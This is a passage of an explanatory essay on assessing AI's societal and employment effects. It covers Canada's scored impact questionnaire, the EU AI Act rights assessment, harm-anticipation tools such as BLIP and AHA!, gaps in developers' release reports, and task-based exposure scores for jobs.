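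British school exams show why these changes matter. In 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to predict students' grades. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham et al., 2023) reports that 40% of students got lower grades than expected, and that poorer students suffered disproportionately. After protests the government withdrew the grades within days, but universities then struggled with unexpected numbers of students, an indirect effect that was much harder to undo.

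### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they use software to make or support an administrative decision about someone, such as whether they qualify for a benefit. The May 2026 version of this questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it.

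The risk questions are worth up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impacts, and 62 for the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

A project with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is at level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to level II. With 61, it gets no deduction, just as if the department had done nothing to mitigate the risks.

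The level determines the department's duties. The table combines the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) with the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in April 2024.

| Level | Score | Expert reviewers | Notice to the public | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | Plain-language notice | Software may decide | None |
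| III | 51–75% | At least one | Notice and published documentation | A human decides | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | Notice and published documentation | A human decides | Treasury Board |

One completed assessment in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model for managing employment insurance work. The model has 30 risk points, or 18% on the current scale. This places it at level I, so the department needs neither a peer review nor a notice.

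The directive requires departments to test for "unintended biases" before launch and then monitor the results for "unintentional outcomes". But the scoring works against this aim, because departments are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it means that a department's ignorance makes its project look safer.

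The impact questions also cover health, economic interests and ecosystems, so an assessor can record an indirect effect that somebody has thought of. However, the questions about reversibility concern the decision itself, and a reversible decision can still have permanent consequences. A British official could have truthfully answered that the government could change a student's grade, and not have considered the effect on university places.

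The directive is weakest on how long effects take to appear. It describes level I effects as typically "reversible and brief" and level IV effects as typically "irreversible and perpetual". These terms describe an effect after it has begun, and none of the listed risk areas covers the delay before it.

The Secretariat accepts that people cannot fully anticipate a system's risks while developing it. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, then update it on a schedule. The peer review has to come early enough to allow changes but late enough for reviewers to examine the actual system. The judges in the breeder reactor case faced the same timing problem.

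### Fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a fundamental-rights assessment for some "high-risk" uses of AI, a legal category that includes credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits. The organization that uses the system must carry out the assessment. This requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance.

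Before first using the system, the organization has to describe

1. the process in which it will use the system,
2. how long and how often it will use it,
3. the groups of people the use is likely to affect,
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups,
5. how humans will oversee the system, and
6. what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

It sends the results to a regulator and must update them if the facts change. There is no score.

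The EU postponed the start of this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Parliament Approves Amendments to the AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) reports that Parliament approved the amending law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council of the EU then gave its final approval. *The AI Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026), from a network of digital rights groups, calls the change a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". As of December 2026, no organization yet had to carry out the assessment, so nobody knew how well it worked.

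In principle, the assessment can capture an unintended effect, such as a credit model refusing too many applicants from one ethnic group. It can also capture an indirect effect, such as that of a refused loan on the applicant's children, if the assessor decides that the children belong to an affected group. The assessor could include delayed harms too, but the law does not specify how far ahead to look.

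The assessment is poorly suited to effects that arise because many organizations use the same system. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse a given good applicant is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If they all use the same model and data, it can be as high as 1 in 20. Each bank could correctly report a 5% error rate without having to report that some good applicants could not borrow from any of the three.

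### What computer scientists do without a legal duty

Many effects of AI begin in research that neither of these rules covers. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers for a 2023 study. Eighteen had seen their own work produce unintended consequences, but none proactively looked for them. Ten said they did not spend enough time considering them, and four said they spent none.

The researchers usually reacted after something had gone wrong. One group released a demonstration of a language system, expecting little interest, and the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. Three researchers had abandoned a project or idea after discovering its consequences late. Others assumed that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their university's ethics board would notice a problem. These boards protect people who take part in a study, and US federal rules prevent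 them from reviewing the study's consequences for society.

Written templates could give researchers a method, but few people had tested them. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom trial in which teams used one of three prominent assessment forms to assess either an imaginary general chatbot or an imaginary chatbot that interviewed job candidates. It concluded that such forms could help people imagine harms.

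Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, tested a template for considering how research could harm society. They designed it with 25 industry researchers and 16 specialists, then gave 15 research interns at a large technology company a week to use it on real projects. The interns spent 83 minutes on it on average, with times ranging from 25 minutes to two and a half hours. Twelve said the template had convinced them, or convinced them further, that they should consider harm to society, and all 15 would recommend it. But eight were neutral or negative about using it again, mainly because they found it too long or unsuited to their field.

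### Prompting people with examples

Two of the researchers behind the 2023 interviews helped build a tool that supplies examples of undesirable consequences. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool collects articles from four technology magazines and uses a language model to pick out and summarize the consequences they report. It kept 2,616 of 42,405 articles on social media, voice assistants and virtual reality. Of 50 summaries checked, 42 were accurate.

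Nine computer scientists who worked on these technologies then listed as many consequences as they could, first from memory, then by searching online, and finally with BLIP. Each number in the table counts only consequences the participant had not already listed.

| Method | New consequences, on average | Minutes spent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6.11 | 7.5 |
| Online search | 3.88 | 8.2 |
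| BLIP | 7.00 | 10.5 |

Participants used BLIP last, after they had run out of obvious ideas, so its result is impressive. Part of its advantage over searching online came from the extra time they had. At the rate they found consequences online, they would have found about five in 10.5 minutes. BLIP also made the task easier, because they could recognize a consequence on the screen instead of thinking of one. In a second study, six other researchers found an average of 7.67 relevant articles for their own projects, and three said they would use BLIP for future projects.

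BLIP can help researchers find effects they do not know about, but only if somebody has already reported them. Merton would have attributed a researcher's failure to anticipate such effects to ignorance or habit.

AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI) generates possible harms instead of collecting past ones. For a hiring system, it makes a table with a row for each kind of person affected, such as the applicant, the hiring manager, the applicant's family and future applicants. The columns describe errors, such as rejecting a qualified person. For each cell, the program writes a short story that ends with "you may be harmed because", and paid participants and a language model complete it. Black proposed a similar approach in 1971, which was to collect ideas from all kinds of people.

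Buçinca and her colleagues tried this on five systems, collecting 4,113 answers from 98 people and GPT-3, an early language model. Only 7% were nonsense or described no harm. For hiring, the answers from people and those from GPT-3 each covered about 11 kinds of harm per affected group. Together they covered 13.6, so each set included some that the other lacked.

To examine effects that build up, part of the experiment compared stories about a single error with stories about a repeated one. The kinds of harm did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that repetition makes no difference, because the two versions could differ as little as "a post" and "posts", and readers may not have noticed. A better test would have described the same applicant being rejected for the fiftieth time.

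Nine specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results from AHA! and found harms they thought they would have missed. Some worried that instead of thinking of harms, users would have to read through thousands of them. The tool also gives no probabilities, so readers have to decide which harms deserve attention. In *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024) criticized the AHA! paper for explaining little about how the program worked, and built their own program for the assessment that the AI Act requires.

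Newer tools can make causal chains harder to see. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) prompts a language model for one specific risk in under ten words. That length suits a note on a shared board, but it is too short to set out a chain like Coates's path from television to divorce, so a reader could not check the steps.

### What developers report, and what they leave out

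When companies release a large AI model, they usually publish a report on how they tested it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 of these release reports and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It checked each for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it did not mention and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation.

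Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. The gap overstates the difference in diligence because Reuel and colleagues chose the two groups differently. They included every official release they selected, even if its report mentioned none of the subjects, but found the outside studies by searching for those subjects. Their search would have missed an outsider who ignored privacy. The scores also measure how fully an evaluation was described rather than how good the test was.

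In the developers' reports, average scores for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers had shown that they could publish these figures, and an international standard for counting the emissions of digital services existed by 2022. One developer told the interviewers that the environment had become "a touchy subject". Another said that companies ran such evaluations if they helped to sell the product or if regulation forced them to. Only about 8% of release reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators.

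These omissions mostly concern direct effects. Reuel and colleagues did not survey effects on society as a whole, such as inequality and changes in employment, because these depend on how people use a model. Their labour category covers the people who help make a model but not those whose jobs it may change.

### Employment: from tasks to scores

A company that replaces part of its accounts department with AI would not normally have to complete either of the official assessments described above. Economists have instead studied AI's effects on employment by estimating how "exposed" each occupation is.

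In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. They put 47% of American jobs at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what was technically possible, but many readers took the figure as a forecast of unemployment. More Americans had jobs ten years later than in 2013, though that does not quite refute the estimate.

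Later researchers scored individual tasks. Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues published a widely used method in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They started with the US government's list of the tasks in each occupation. People and a language model rated whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task scored 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if the chatbot needed additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores.

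| Invented tasks of a bookkeeper | Rating | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Write routine letters to clients | Chatbot alone | 1 |
| Summarize new tax guidance | Chatbot alone | 1 |
| Match invoices to payments | Chatbot with other software | 0.5 |
| Prepare monthly accounts | Chatbot with other software | 0.5 |
| Collect paper receipts from shops | Not exposed | 0 |
| Average | | 0.6 |

If AI halves the time needed for four of a bookkeeper's five equally long tasks, the bookkeeper saves 40% of the working day. A score of 0.6 for that job therefore does not mean that AI can do 60% of it. Eloundou and her colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. They did not forecast how many workers would lose their jobs, or when.

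### Direct and indirect effects on jobs

The time saved is the direct effect. What happens to the number of bookkeepers also depends on an indirect one, the response of customers to lower prices. If each set of accounts needs 40% less work and fees fall by the same proportion, the number of bookkeepers changes by a factor of

0.6^(1 − e)

where e measures how strongly demand responds to price. If e is 0.5, employment falls by 23%. If e is 1, it stays the same, because the extra business exactly makes up for the saving. If e is 1.5, it rises by 29%. The exposure score is 0.6 in all three cases. This is the rebound that Jevons described for coal, with labour in place of fuel.

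By 2026 there was enough data to look for the effects. The results from three countries differ.

| Country | Finding reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, without widespread displacement |
| France | Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount |
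| Canada | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

The American figure comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, the French one from the Banque de France, and the Canadian one from Statistics Canada. None of the three indicates a collapse in employment across the exposed occupations, but the American and French results suggest that the scores identify jobs in which something has changed for young people.

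It is harder to tell how much of that change AI caused. The Canadian result suggests that something else, such as a weaker economy, was reducing youth hiring everywhere. If hiring fell by 12% in exposed jobs and 10% in the others, then on a simple comparison AI would explain at most about 2 of the 12 percentage points.

Comparing employment between two groups can also exaggerate job losses. Suppose 100 young people would work in exposed occupations and 100 in other occupations, but ten from the first group find work in the second instead. The exposed group now has 90 workers and the other has 110, a gap of 18%, although nobody is unemployed. The move also raises employment in the comparison group, so a researcher who treats that group as unaffected will count it twice. The ten workers may still be worse off if their new jobs pay less.

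### Small or delayed?

The French finding that total headcount had not fallen discernibly could mean that the effect is small or that it is still at an early stage. Headcount is a stock and hiring is one of the flows into it, so a large change in hiring shows up slowly in headcount. For example, in an occupation with 1,000 workers, a tenth might leave each year and employers might normally hire 100 replacements. Employers could then cut hiring to 80 a year permanently, or cut it to 80 for a single year and then return to 100.

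| Years after the change | Workers, if hiring stays at 80 | Workers, if hiring recovers after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 980 | 980 |
| 2 | 962 | 982 |
| 5 | 918 | 987 |
| 10 | 870 | 992 |

After one year the two cases are identical, and a fall of 2% could easily be hidden by the ordinary variation in a labour survey. Over time, employment in the first case falls towards 800 workers, a loss of a fifth. Researchers can tell the cases apart only by following hiring for several more years. They should also follow the age of the workforce, because an occupation that stops training beginners may run short of experienced people a decade later, an effect that no exposure score includes.

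Exposure scores also go out of date. Raters in 2023 judged that year's chatbots and the software they could then imagine, and models have since become much more capable. If employment later falls in an occupation with a low score, the cause may be a delayed effect of the technology that was rated or a quick effect of a newer one.

### Assessment after release

These difficulties are the best argument for continuing to assess AI after its release, as Guston and Sarewitz wanted assessors to do for research programmes. Some effects arise only when millions of people use a system, and the company may change the model in the meantime. Effects on employment are easier to assess because statistical agencies were measuring employment long before the first chatbots.

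Registers of AI incidents are one source of evidence. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose. A register suits events with a date and an identifiable victim, such as a wrongful arrest. It would not show that a company hired 80 people instead of 100, because there is no incident to report and the 20 people who would have been hired don't know they were affected.

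The main objection is the workload. Developers told Reuel and colleagues that designing new evaluations was very time-consuming and that they lacked staff for it, and a new duty would be hardest on small companies. Canada addresses this by reviewing some systems more often than others, especially those that affect many people or have a high impact level. This is sensible for known risks, but the impact level comes from the first assessment, so a department that overlooked a serious effect may also have reason to review the system less often.

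Access to data is the harder problem. Outsiders can test a model for bias by questioning it, but they cannot learn this way how many people labelled its training data or how much electricity it used. One interviewee said that some computing providers would not even reveal a data centre's postcode, which outsiders need to estimate its emissions. Reuel and colleagues propose standard forms, secure public systems for reporting energy use, and legal protection for companies that disclose problems in good faith.

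Evidence of AI's effects on employment is split between AI companies, which know what tasks people give their models, and employers, which know whom they hired and which departing workers they didn't replace. Both have commercial reasons to keep their records secret, as well as good reasons to protect the privacy of users and staff. Without a way to link the two kinds of record, researchers must keep using exposure scores, which show where AI could save time, in place of data on where employers have used it.
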